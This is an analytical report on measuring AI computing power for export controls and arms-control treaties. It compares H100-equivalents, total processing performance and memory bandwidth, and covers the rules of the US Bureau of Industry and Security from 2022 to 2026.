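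However, bandwidth per chip is a poor guide to how fast inference capacity has grown. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If memory bandwidth alone decided inference speed, inference capacity would probably have grown more slowly than compute. Better links between chips presumably account for some of the difference. The index is new and covers one kind of work, but a limit set in H100e might have left out more than half of that year's growth in what the chips could do.

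This gap is one example of a broader weakness in H100e, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper. The formula leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnects, which Epoch AI's hardware analysis lists among the things that affect how a large cluster performs.

### Chips that no longer work

The database adds up sales without subtracting chips that have broken or been thrown away. Epoch AI argues that this makes little difference while sales grow so fast. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so chips sold before that year made up only a third of it by the end of the year. In the January table, A100s and their Chinese-market version, the A800, are 5% of the chips but less than 2% of the H100e, so the total would barely change even if all of them had failed.

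A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose that sales, measured in H100e, grow by a factor g each year and that every chip lasts L years. In the long run, the share of all computing power ever sold that has already died is

g⁻ᴸ.

Epoch AI thinks that a chip typically lasts three to six years, and IFP found that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. If chips last four years and sales grow 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the period since 2022, dead chips are less than 1% of the total. A more recent Epoch AI estimate puts growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year, which would raise that share to about 3%.

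But a treaty might hold growth to 10% a year (g = 1.1). With the same four-year life, retired chips would then eventually make up 68% of cumulative sales. Ignoring retirement works only while sales grow rapidly, and a treaty would be trying to stop that growth.

A declaration would therefore need a rule for removing chips, and states could abuse it. Under a cap, scrapping three A100s makes room for roughly one H100, so a state might report working A100s as scrapped and keep them running elsewhere. Before the parties set their baselines, a state might instead leave dead chips on its list to get a higher limit later. Inspectors could ask to see old chips destroyed, or test a sample of the chips a state claims still work.

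### When the H100 is obsolete

By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chip's decline does not by itself make the unit less useful, because the formula uses only the number 1,979. A different reference chip would rescale every total without changing the ratio between any two countries.

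H100-equivalents would become harder to calculate if chipmakers stopped prioritizing 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA has already cut the INT8 rate to almost nothing on the B300, and chipmakers could do the same to FP8 if companies learn to train well in FP4. A future chip might then have a high FP4 rate and a very low FP8 rate. The parties would want to rate it in FP4, but the H100 has no FP4 rate to divide by.

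States could use a newer chip that supports both FP8 and FP4 as a bridge. If a future chip performed 18,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, twice the B200's rate, it would be worth about 4.5 H100e, because a B200 is worth 2.3. With the B300 as the bridge, it would be worth only 3.0, because the B300 has the same FP8 rate as the B200 but a higher FP4 rate. Choosing the B200 would therefore make every later chip's value 50% higher than choosing the B300. States with many old chips would prefer the B300 because it keeps the new chips' values low, and states buying new chips would also prefer it if they were close to a cap. It would be easier for states to agree on a rule for new formats before they know which of them it will favor.

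### Power as a cross-check

The database also gives a total in watts. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most electricity the chip can draw continuously. A whole data center draws about twice as much as its chips, because of cooling and other equipment. (The January table lists a million older Amazon chips at zero watts, apparently for lack of a figure.)

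The totals of 15 million H100e and over 10 gigawatts are both calculated from the same estimated number of chips, so the power total isn't an independent check on the H100e total. If the chip estimate is too high, both totals will be too high. Power is independent evidence only when someone measures it at the site. Epoch AI does something similar in another dataset, which estimates the power capacity of large data centers from satellite images and permits.

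To turn measured power into H100e, an inspector has to know which chips are inside. The values below come from the January table.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Maximum power | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 400 W | 2,674 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 400 W | 1,269 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 W | 912 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 700 W | 700 |
| B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 W | 554 |
| B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 W | 475 |
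| TPUv7 | 2.33 | 960 W | 412 |

A data center that draws a gigawatt has about 500 megawatts for its chips. Those chips could amount to 187,000 H100e if they are all H20s, 714,000 if they are all H100s, or over a million if they are all B200s. Knowing only the power draw therefore leaves the H100e total uncertain by a factor of more than five.

Power draw works better as a test of a declared list. If a state declares 500,000 A100s at one site, the chips should draw at most 200 megawatts and the whole site about 400. If the site draws 800, it probably contains undeclared equipment. Even at 400 megawatts, it could still have undeclared chips, because the state could have replaced the A100s with 167,000 B200s, which use the same power and have 2.7 times the H100e. A low reading proves little, since chips draw less than their maximum when they are idle or when the operator limits their power.

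A national total can be unreliable even when a few sites are measured well. Epoch AI used satellite data and statements by Amazon to estimate that two large campuses had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It combined this with assumptions about the campuses' share of Amazon's stock and published a total of 2.5 million in early January. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The correction removes about 740,000 H100e, which is 4% of the world total in the January table but 44% of the estimate for Trainium2. The two campuses would account for most of the 1.4 million, so the error probably came from the assumptions about chips elsewhere.

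## Total processing performance: US export thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

Chipmakers have had much more reason to design around total processing performance (TPP) than around H100-equivalents, which so far are used mostly by researchers. Since 2022 the US government has used TPP, or an earlier version of it, to decide which AI chips companies need a license to sell to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, has set new limits three times. NVIDIA responded to the first set with a new chip about a month later.

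### How to calculate TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The MacTOPS figure is the theoretical dense peak in whichever format gives the highest result.

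The H100 SXM performs 989.5 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. In FP8 the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same (2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832). NVIDIA also lists 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for scientific simulations. The 64-bit figure would give only 4,288, so it doesn't affect the chip's TPP.

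As the H100 shows, multiplying by bit length puts different formats on the same scale. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the limit had instead been 600 trillion operations per second in a chip's fastest format, the A100 would exceed it, with 624 trillion in INT8. A chip that performed 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and had no 8-bit mode would stay under the limit, even though it would be 60% faster than the A100 on 16-bit work. The second chip's TPP is 8,000 and the A100's is 4,992, which matches their order in 16-bit speed.

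The Bureau of Industry and Security first defined the measure in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which multiplied bit length by "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, and counted almost anything as an operation, including manipulating single bits. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation, and the bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Its 2023 formula counts only multiply-accumulates.

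The 2022 version also used the longest number among an operation's inputs and outputs, whereas the 2023 version uses only the inputs. The difference matters because AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. Read literally, the 2022 wording would double the A100's FP16 score from 4,992 to 9,984 and quadruple its INT8 score, since the INT8 running total is also 32 bits long. The A100 was over the limit either way, but in national declarations, two states that read the definition differently could report totals for the same chips that differ by a factor of two or four.

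Analog chips, which calculate with continuous signals, have no natural bit length. The 2022 rule treated them as eight-bit, but the 2023 entry covers only digital processing units. A treaty would need a convention for analog chips if they became common.

### October 2022: slower links

The 2022 rule required companies to get a license to sell a chip to China if its bit length times TOPS was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The data rate was the total across all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to ordinary working memory. The A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. The H100 was far above both.

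Fortune (2023) explains that the government chose link speed because chips with fast links are well suited to networking in data centers and supercomputers. It also reports that in August 2022 NVIDIA had expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China, which were now at risk.

In November 2022, NVIDIA confirmed that it was offering a chip called the A800 in China. The A800 kept the A100's arithmetic performance but had slower links to other chips. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, it exchanges data with other chips at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described the A800 as the first reported effort by a US company to make advanced processors for China that follow the new rules. NVIDIA said that nobody could program the chip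 to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" a faster rate.

The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100 for export to China. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reports that NVIDIA cut the link speed by about half, to around 300 GB/s. But half of the H100's 900 GB/s would be 450 GB/s, and the figure most often given for the H800 is 400 GB/s. NVIDIA declined to disclose exactly how the two chips differ. All three speeds are below 600 GB/s.

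The H800 kept the H100's speed in the formats used for AI, so its TPP was also 15,832, more than three times the limit. NVIDIA could still sell it because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, and the H800 fell short on the other one, which sacrificed less performance.

A year later, the bureau said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It published no measurements, so it is unclear how much training speed the A800 and H800 lost. An A800 has the same TPP as an A100 but two-thirds of its interconnect bandwidth. If the bureau was right, summing TPP would therefore describe a stock of A800s better than summing interconnect bandwidth.

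### October 2023: density instead of links

The 2023 rule removed the link-speed condition, so any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license. This caught both the A800 and the H800. (Confusingly, the bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed test. The revised entry doesn't contain one, although a separate entry for less sensitive chips still has a limit of 150 GB/s.)

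The bureau still considered links between chips, and asked for proposals to exempt products built like the isolated groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart later described. In its example, traffic between a group of up to 256 accelerators and the outside would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The chips would identify each other with cryptographic signatures, using keys stored in tamper-proof hardware.

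With only a TPP limit, a company could sell four chips that are each a quarter of an H100. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit, and together they would match the H100's arithmetic. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. The H100's die has an area of 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4, and a chip made from a quarter of that die would have the same density.

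For data-center chips, the limits work as follows.

| TPP | License needed if density is | Advance notice needed if density is | Exempt if density is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | anything | – | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | below 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | – | – | anything |

The middle column refers to a license exception that requires exporters to notify the bureau before shipping to China. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as an expedited license that exporters must apply for at least 25 days in advance.

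Under these limits, the quarter-size H100 needs a full license. A tenth-size H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and be exempt at any density, so ten of them could still replace one restricted chip. Connecting ten small chips takes more hardware than running one large one, so this smaller loophole may not matter much in practice.

Measuring performance density also helps regulate chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer combines in one package. According to CSET, exporters have had since 2022 to add up the performance of all the dies in a package, and of separate packages on the same circuit board. So a company can't avoid the TPP limit by putting four weak chiplets in one product. If it shipped the chiplets loose for someone else to assemble, each would have a low TPP but still a high performance density.

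### How density treats old and large dies

The combined limits let designers reduce the controls on a chip without lowering its TPP, but only by using more silicon. For example, if two new data-center chips both have a TPP of 4,700 and the first has 300 mm² of silicon, its density is 15.7 and it needs a license. If the second has 800 mm², its density is 5.9, just under the 5.92 threshold, and its seller only has to give notice. To escape the controls entirely at the same TPP, a designer would need more than 2,900 mm², over three times the area of the largest single die that chipmakers can print.

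Older chips benefit because their manufacturing process fits fewer transistors into each square millimeter. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, performs 125 trillion FP16 operations per second on an 815 mm² die. Its TPP is 2,000 and its performance density is about 2.5, so it is exempt. A new chip with the same TPP and the H100's performance density would measure about 103 mm² and need a license.

CSET thinks the bureau wanted this result, probably to catch weaker data-center chips without also catching discontinued ones. Density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is, and denser chips tend to use less energy and make training cheaper. That is a sensible reason to treat the two chips differently in an export rule, but a declaration of computing power should count them the same because they have the same rated speed. Eight V100s add up to a TPP of 16,000, slightly more than an H100.

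The area used to calculate density includes only dies made with non-planar transistors, which usually means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometers or below, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. Separate memory stacks don't count either. However, CSET reports that a Commerce Department official confirmed in November 2023 that caches, the small memories built into a processor, do count. Adding cache lowers a chip's density and can also make it faster on real work, so designers have two reasons to add it.

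### Consumer graphics cards

Graphics cards for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as data-center chips, and the 2023 limits would have covered many of them. The bureau therefore exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Exporting gaming chips at or above 4,800 requires only advance notice. CSET's example is the RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card at the time, which has a TPP of about 5,300 by its published ratings. NVIDIA later sold a slightly slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D, which reportedly stays below 4,800.

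A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a die of 500 mm² has a density of 8. It needs a license for China if the maker sells it as a data-center accelerator, but this rule requires nothing if the maker sells it as a gaming card. According to CSET, regulators and lawyers decide which it is by checking for features specific to data centers, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and by looking at how the company describes the chip in datasheets and press releases. The bureau wasn't fully satisfied with this distinction and asked the public how to define such chips more precisely.

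This may be tolerable in a market where companies have to advertise to customers, but it would be much riskier in a treaty. A state with its own chip industry could ask a manufacturer to call an accelerator a gaming card, and 10,000 chips like the one above have the same total TPP as about 2,500 H100s. The label also doesn't determine where a chip is used, since an operator can install gaming cards in a data center. A declaration could avoid some of these problems by counting every chip above a certain TPP that is installed in a data center, however it is marketed. This would leave out cards in homes and warehouses, but inspectors could at least check the count by looking.

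### January 2026: limits drawn around existing chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy for exports from the United States to China and Macau. License applications to sell restricted chips there had faced a presumption of denial. The bureau now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and if the exporter meets other conditions.

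The bureau chose these limits with particular products in mind, and it names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, so its TPP is about 20,900, less than 1% below the TPP limit. Its bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. NVIDIA's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is far above the TPP limit.

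A tariff announced the next day matched these chips even more closely. Mondaq (2026) reports that the 25% duty applies to chips in two bands, with exemptions for many uses in the United States. The first band, which includes the H200, covers 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers 20,800 to 21,100 TPP with 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s. (The 20,800 figure is the band's lower limit, not the MI325X's own rating.) The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but falls outside both bands because its memory is too slow. A national total in TPP would treat those two chips as interchangeable.

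In 2022 a chip was exempt from the controls if it was below either of two limits, whereas in 2026 it has to be below both to qualify. Slowing down one feature, as Nvidia did with the H800, is no longer enough if the other is still above its limit.

The definitions are also tighter. Memory bandwidth covers all traffic between the processor and DRAM, the standard working memory, whether in the same package or elsewhere on the board. If an exporter doesn't count a connection to DRAM as part of the chip's interconnect bandwidth, it must count it as memory bandwidth, so a designer can't keep bandwidth out of the count by inventing a new kind of connection to memory. But the definition doesn't cover memory built into the processor, which some inference chips rely on heavily.

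The rule also discourages chips designed only for China. For each chip model, the total TPP a company exports to China and Macau can be at most half the total TPP shipped to US customers, so a model with no US sales would have an allowance of zero. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have already been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, although the regulatory text doesn't repeat this condition.

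The 2026 rule takes its definition of TPP from the main entry on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had revised again in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The definition was in the entry's first technical note in 2023 and in the second by 2026. A treaty that borrowed the US definition would have to copy out the text or name an edition. Otherwise, the United States could change the unit on its own.

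### Who checks the figures?

Under the earlier rules, the rating came from the manufacturer. The 2023 definition assumes that a chip's peak rate is the highest figure its maker claims in a manual or brochure. This works reasonably well when customers buy chips for their speed and the maker has a reason to advertise it, but it gives no protection if the maker and the buyer both want a low official figure.

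Checking a chip's TPP before it is made is harder still. CSET notes that foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, lack the technology to calculate TPP or density from customers' design files, so they rely mainly on what customers tell them. The bureau therefore requires foundries to investigate further if a product will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors visiting a state's own chip factories could use a similar rough screen before anyone had agreed on a chip's rating.

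The January 2026 rule also requires an independent laboratory to confirm before each shipment that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are at or below the figures in the license application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the deal or benefit from the export beyond its fee. It may test a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself. The exporter must explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster chip under an old name. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

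The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced that the testing would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the rule's laboratory requirements mention only technical capabilities and functions.

This is the most detailed official procedure so far for checking a unit like TPP, and a treaty could reuse much of it. But the rule doesn't specify how the laboratory should measure a theoretical peak, which is difficult because running a program on the chip gives only a lower bound. If a chip declared at 1,000 trillion operations per second reaches 700 trillion in a test, its true peak could be 1,000 trillion or 1,500 trillion.

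A better method is to calculate the peak from the chip's design. The H100 SXM has 132 processing blocks, each of which can perform 2,048 FP16 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and it runs at about 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the three gives about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, the same as the MacTOPS used above. A laboratory can measure the clock speed and test how many blocks are active. It then has to make sure that new software can't raise the clock speed or switch on more blocks after testing. NVIDIA's assurance about the A800 concerned this kind of change.

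A treaty would also need to change who tests chips and which errors the test looks for. China would be unlikely to accept a procedure that lets only American laboratories on American soil rate chips. The US test checks only for understatement, because an exporter gains by making a chip look weak. A treaty laboratory would also have to catch states that overstate their chips to get a higher baseline. Finally, the US government can insist on a test because the exporter wants a license, but a state needs no export license for chips it makes and uses at home.

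### From one chip to a national total

All these thresholds apply to a single chip. They determine whether a given model needs a license, and in their basic form they don't limit how many exempt chips a country may buy. A million V100s would have a total TPP of 2 billion, as much as 126,000 H100s, yet none of them would need a license under the 2023 limits. When a commenter asked how the chip thresholds related to an older measure in the same regulations, the bureau replied that the older measure describes the aggregate performance of several chips, while the new ones apply to a single chip.

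Some of the designs that got chips under the export thresholds wouldn't lower a national total of TPP. An H800 would add 15,832, the same as an H100, so a state couldn't reduce its total by slowing the links between chips. Four quarter-size chips would add as much as one whole chip, and spreading a design over more silicon wouldn't change the total either. A treaty that summed TPP over all chips wouldn't need performance density, which solves a problem that thresholds create. Adding up the densities of different chips would also give a meaningless number.

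The small-chip problem would come back if a treaty set a minimum size for chips that states have to declare. With a minimum of 1,600, a state could fill its data centers with chips rated at 1,583 and declare nothing. A treaty probably needs some minimum, since nobody wants to count the processors in phones and cars. Setting it low would be safer for chips installed in data centers, where ten small chips can do the work of one large one.

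If declarations only summed TPP, states could still favor chips like the H20, whose fast memory adds nothing to the total. The 2026 limit on memory bandwidth suggests that the US government no longer considers TPP alone sufficient, at least for chips as powerful as the H200. Under a treaty, states could likewise declare two totals, one in TPP and one in memory bandwidth, with a limit on each.

The history is weaker evidence about how states would behave. NVIDIA wanted to sell as many chips as the law allowed, and it published enough about them for buyers to judge them. A government that declares its own stock has no customers to inform and may care more about secrecy. The episode does show how quickly a capable designer can respond when a limit applies to one figure on a datasheet. The A800 appeared in about a month, and the bureau took a year to close the gap. The bureau could do that by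 rewriting its own rule, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on every such change.

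## Sums of total processing performance as limits for countries and data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried to control how many chips a country or company can collect by limiting aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' total processing performance. It first did so in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but which was never enforced. In November 2026, BIS set a new limit for data centers that rent computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

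### Allocations for countries and buyers

The Diffusion Rule would have required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), an exception covered 18 allies and partners. BIS would normally have refused licenses for the most sensitive destinations and approved them for many countries in between, up to a cap per country. The widely reported cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

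For smaller orders, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) would have let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, enough for 1,699 H100s. Buyers located or headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, would not have qualified.

BIS anticipated several ways a buyer might get around such a limit by splitting an order. Shipments from all exporters counted toward the same limit, even if they went through different intermediaries. BIS treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so its subsidiaries shared one allowance. Since each exporter knows only about its own shipments, the buyer had to certify that it hadn't used up its allowance and notify BIS once it had. Exporters also had to give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 202 H100s.

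Some gaps remained. A company could have imported 1,699 H100s on December 31 and another 1,699 the next day. These small orders also reportedly didn't count against the country's three-year cap, so 30 unrelated companies could together have imported 807 million TPP in one year, more than the entire cap.

The exception also limited annual imports, whereas a national declaration covers the chips a country has at a given time. A company that used its full allowance for five years would have received 134.5 million TPP, the equivalent of about 8,500 H100s. An inspector who found those chips would have to check when each one arrived to tell whether the company had broken the limit.

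Performance density still affected the total because it helped determine which chips counted. BIS added up only chips at or above the threshold for a full China license, so a chip with a TPP of 4,700 and 800 mm² of silicon would have counted as zero. A buyer could have imported 10,000 of these chips, worth 47 million TPP or almost 3,000 H100s, without using any of its allowance. A treaty could avoid this by defining which chips count separately from which chips are advanced.

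The rule also set limits as percentages. Mondaq reports that certain approved companies could build data centers abroad without further licenses if they kept at least 75% of their controlled advanced chips in the United States and allied countries. Percentages also depend on the unit. A company with 75,000 A100s at home and 25,000 B300s abroad would have 75% of its chips at home but only 22% of its TPP.

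BIS announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no record of how well exporters and buyers could have kept these running totals. A few provisions survive, including an exception for manufacturing (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The limit on rented computing power

By the mid-2020s, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as a result. BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026.

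Under the rule, exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum over all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. A treaty that copied this wording should make clear that a server and the chips inside it count only once.

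The limit applies to the access these companies receive, not to the size of the data center, so an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, which is the same calculation rounded down. The table shows how many chips of each type fit under the limit and what they can do together.

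| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within 12 million TPP | Their dense FP16 rate | Their dense 8-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 0.75 exaFLOP/s | 1.50 exaFLOP/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 0.75 exaFLOP/s | 1.50 exaFLOP/s |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 0.75 exaFLOP/s | 1.50 exaFLOP/s |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 0.50 exaFLOP/s | 1.00 exaFLOP/s |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 0.34 exaFLOP/s | 1.49 exaFLOP/s |

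The limit allows one-ninth as many Rubin packages as H100s. By NVIDIA's preliminary figures, a rack of 72 Rubin packages totals 10.1 million TPP, so an operator could rent one rack to these customers but not two.

The limit permits fewer of the newer chips, but from the A100 to the B200 their combined 16-bit or 8-bit speed stays the same, as it should under a limit on performance. But the B300 gets its TPP from its very fast FP4 mode, so a customer who trains in 8 bits can rent only two-thirds as much useful speed in B300s as in H100s. With Rubin, the 8-bit rate recovers but the 16-bit rate falls to less than half. Chipmakers' design changes have made the limit stricter for some work without any decision by BIS.

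Memory bandwidth varies even more. Within the limit, 757 H100s can read about 2.5 petabytes per second from memory, 757 H200s can read 3.6, and 222 B300s can read only 1.8. The best choice for inference that depends on memory bandwidth might be 2,403 older A100s, which together can read 4.8 petabytes per second but would use about three times as much power as the B300s.

TPP is also a rate, so it doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. If 757 H100s run for a year at half their rated FP16 speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the 10²⁵ at which EU law puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models. A customer who rents the same chips for one day gets 1/365 as many operations, but the TPP is still 12 million.

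WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much. The two limits aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one allowed new imports every year and the new one limits what a data center can provide at any time, so the gap grows each year. The limit may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up capacity.

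### Splitting capacity between sites

If the limit applied only to single data centers, an operator could rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of four sites. Each site would stay under the limit at 7.9 million TPP, but the customers would have 31.7 million in total. BIS therefore also adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that work as a single pool through physical or digital connections.

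The definition depends on how operators use the connection. As Morrison Foerster summarizes it, linked sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A definition based on network speed, like those in some treaty proposals, would be easier to measure, but an operator could avoid it by setting its connection just below the specified speed. To avoid a functional definition, the operator has to run its sites separately.

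The drawback is that it is hard to define what counts as one data center. Cloud companies routinely move work and copies of data between sites, so a broad reading could treat a company's worldwide network as one data center. A narrow reading might cover only sites that run the same job together. Two inspectors who agreed on every chip and cable could therefore reach different totals. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they provide to companies from the listed countries.

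Even a broad reading may not cover a customer who splits its rentals among many operators. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators in different countries. It has access to 14,000 H100s, or 222 million TPP, but no single data center has crossed the limit. If the company connected the sites for one training run, BIS could argue that they were linked. But if it used them to answer its own customers' questions, each site could run its own copy of the model without needing to exchange data with the others.

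To close this gap, someone would have to add up capacity by customer as well as by site, and no single operator has the records to do this. A limit on a country's total doesn't have this problem as long as the declaration covers every site, because splitting chips between sites doesn't change the total.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Three states might have to declare a rented chip: the host country, the owner's home country and the user's home country. The chip's location is the easiest to inspect, but a limit based on it would let states rent abroad the chips they couldn't have at home.

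BIS counts by user, so the relevant total can change without any chip moving. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data center can come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to companies from the listed countries. The rule also covers computing power that a customer from elsewhere uses to train models for such a company. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

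BIS also argues that an older rule already covers chips for a data center if a company from a listed country remotely uses more than 50% of its "total compute". Whether a customer exceeds that threshold can depend on the unit. In a data center with 1,000 A100s and 400 H100s, a customer who rents all the A100s has 71% of the chips but 44% of the TPP.

Exporters need no license under the new control if the data center provides computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. BIS says it made the exemption because recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

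A Chinese retailer could thus rent 10,000 H100s (158 million TPP) for recommendations, while a Chinese AI lab could rent only 757 in the same data center before exporters needed a license. The retailer's chips could also train a language model. Their specifications are the same for either use, so replacing TPP with H100-equivalents or memory bandwidth wouldn't help inspectors notice the switch.

States might want similar exemptions in a treaty, perhaps for weather forecasting or medical research. They could still list exempt chips in the inventory, with a separate total, so that other states would know how much computing power was exempt because of a promise about its use. But checking that promise would require access to what the chips are running, which is much more intrusive than counting them.

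### Limits relative to another country

A fixed TPP limit becomes a smaller share of the world's total AI computing power as that total grows. Some US proposals instead tie China's limit to what the United States has or to what China can make.

The January 2026 rule on exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) describes its 50% cap in two ways. BIS's introduction compares shipments of the product to China and Macau with shipments to US customers, while the binding text compares the aggregate TPP of those shipments. In practice both give the same limit, because the comparison covers one product at a time. If US customers have bought 100,000 H200s, the cap is 50,000 chips by either measure.

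If companies could pool their products, 100,000 H200s would create an allowance of 792 million TPP, which a company could fill with 334,000 H20s instead of 50,000 H200s. Those H20s would have more than five times the total memory bandwidth of the 50,000 H200s. Keeping the products separate prevents this substitution.

The cap counts all US shipments since a product went on sale. If US customers had bought a million H200s over several years, the exporter could, with BIS's approval, ship 500,000 to China at once without exceeding 50%. That would be 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the Diffusion Rule reportedly allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The cap also doesn't limit China's total stock, because it doesn't cover Chinese chips and every new product that qualifies gets its own allowance.

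In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the chair of the US House select committee on China, proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of the US total. Epoch AI's estimates of where chips have ended up imply that China already has about 14% of the US total, measured in 8-bit H100-equivalents. The ratio in memory bandwidth is probably higher, because China has so many H20s.

Under a limit of this kind, China's allowance grows with the US stock. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI estimates for the world since 2024, after about two and a half years China could have as much computing power as the United States has today. The limit would preserve the US lead but wouldn't keep China below any particular level of capability. China would also benefit if the reported US total were too high, so the United States would have a reason to understate its own stock.

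The SCALE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead test each chip against a relative limit, 110% of what China makes itself. The result can depend on the unit. If the benchmark is Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,000 and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, the TPP limit is about 13,200, so the H20 passes and the H100 fails. If the test uses memory bandwidth, the limit is about 3.5 TB/s and the results are reversed.

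A test based on Chinese chips also gives Huawei a reason to advertise high ratings, since these would let its customers import better US chips, though Huawei might not want that competition. The test would need a rule for chips that China can make only in small numbers. Otherwise, a few samples could raise the limit for millions of imports.
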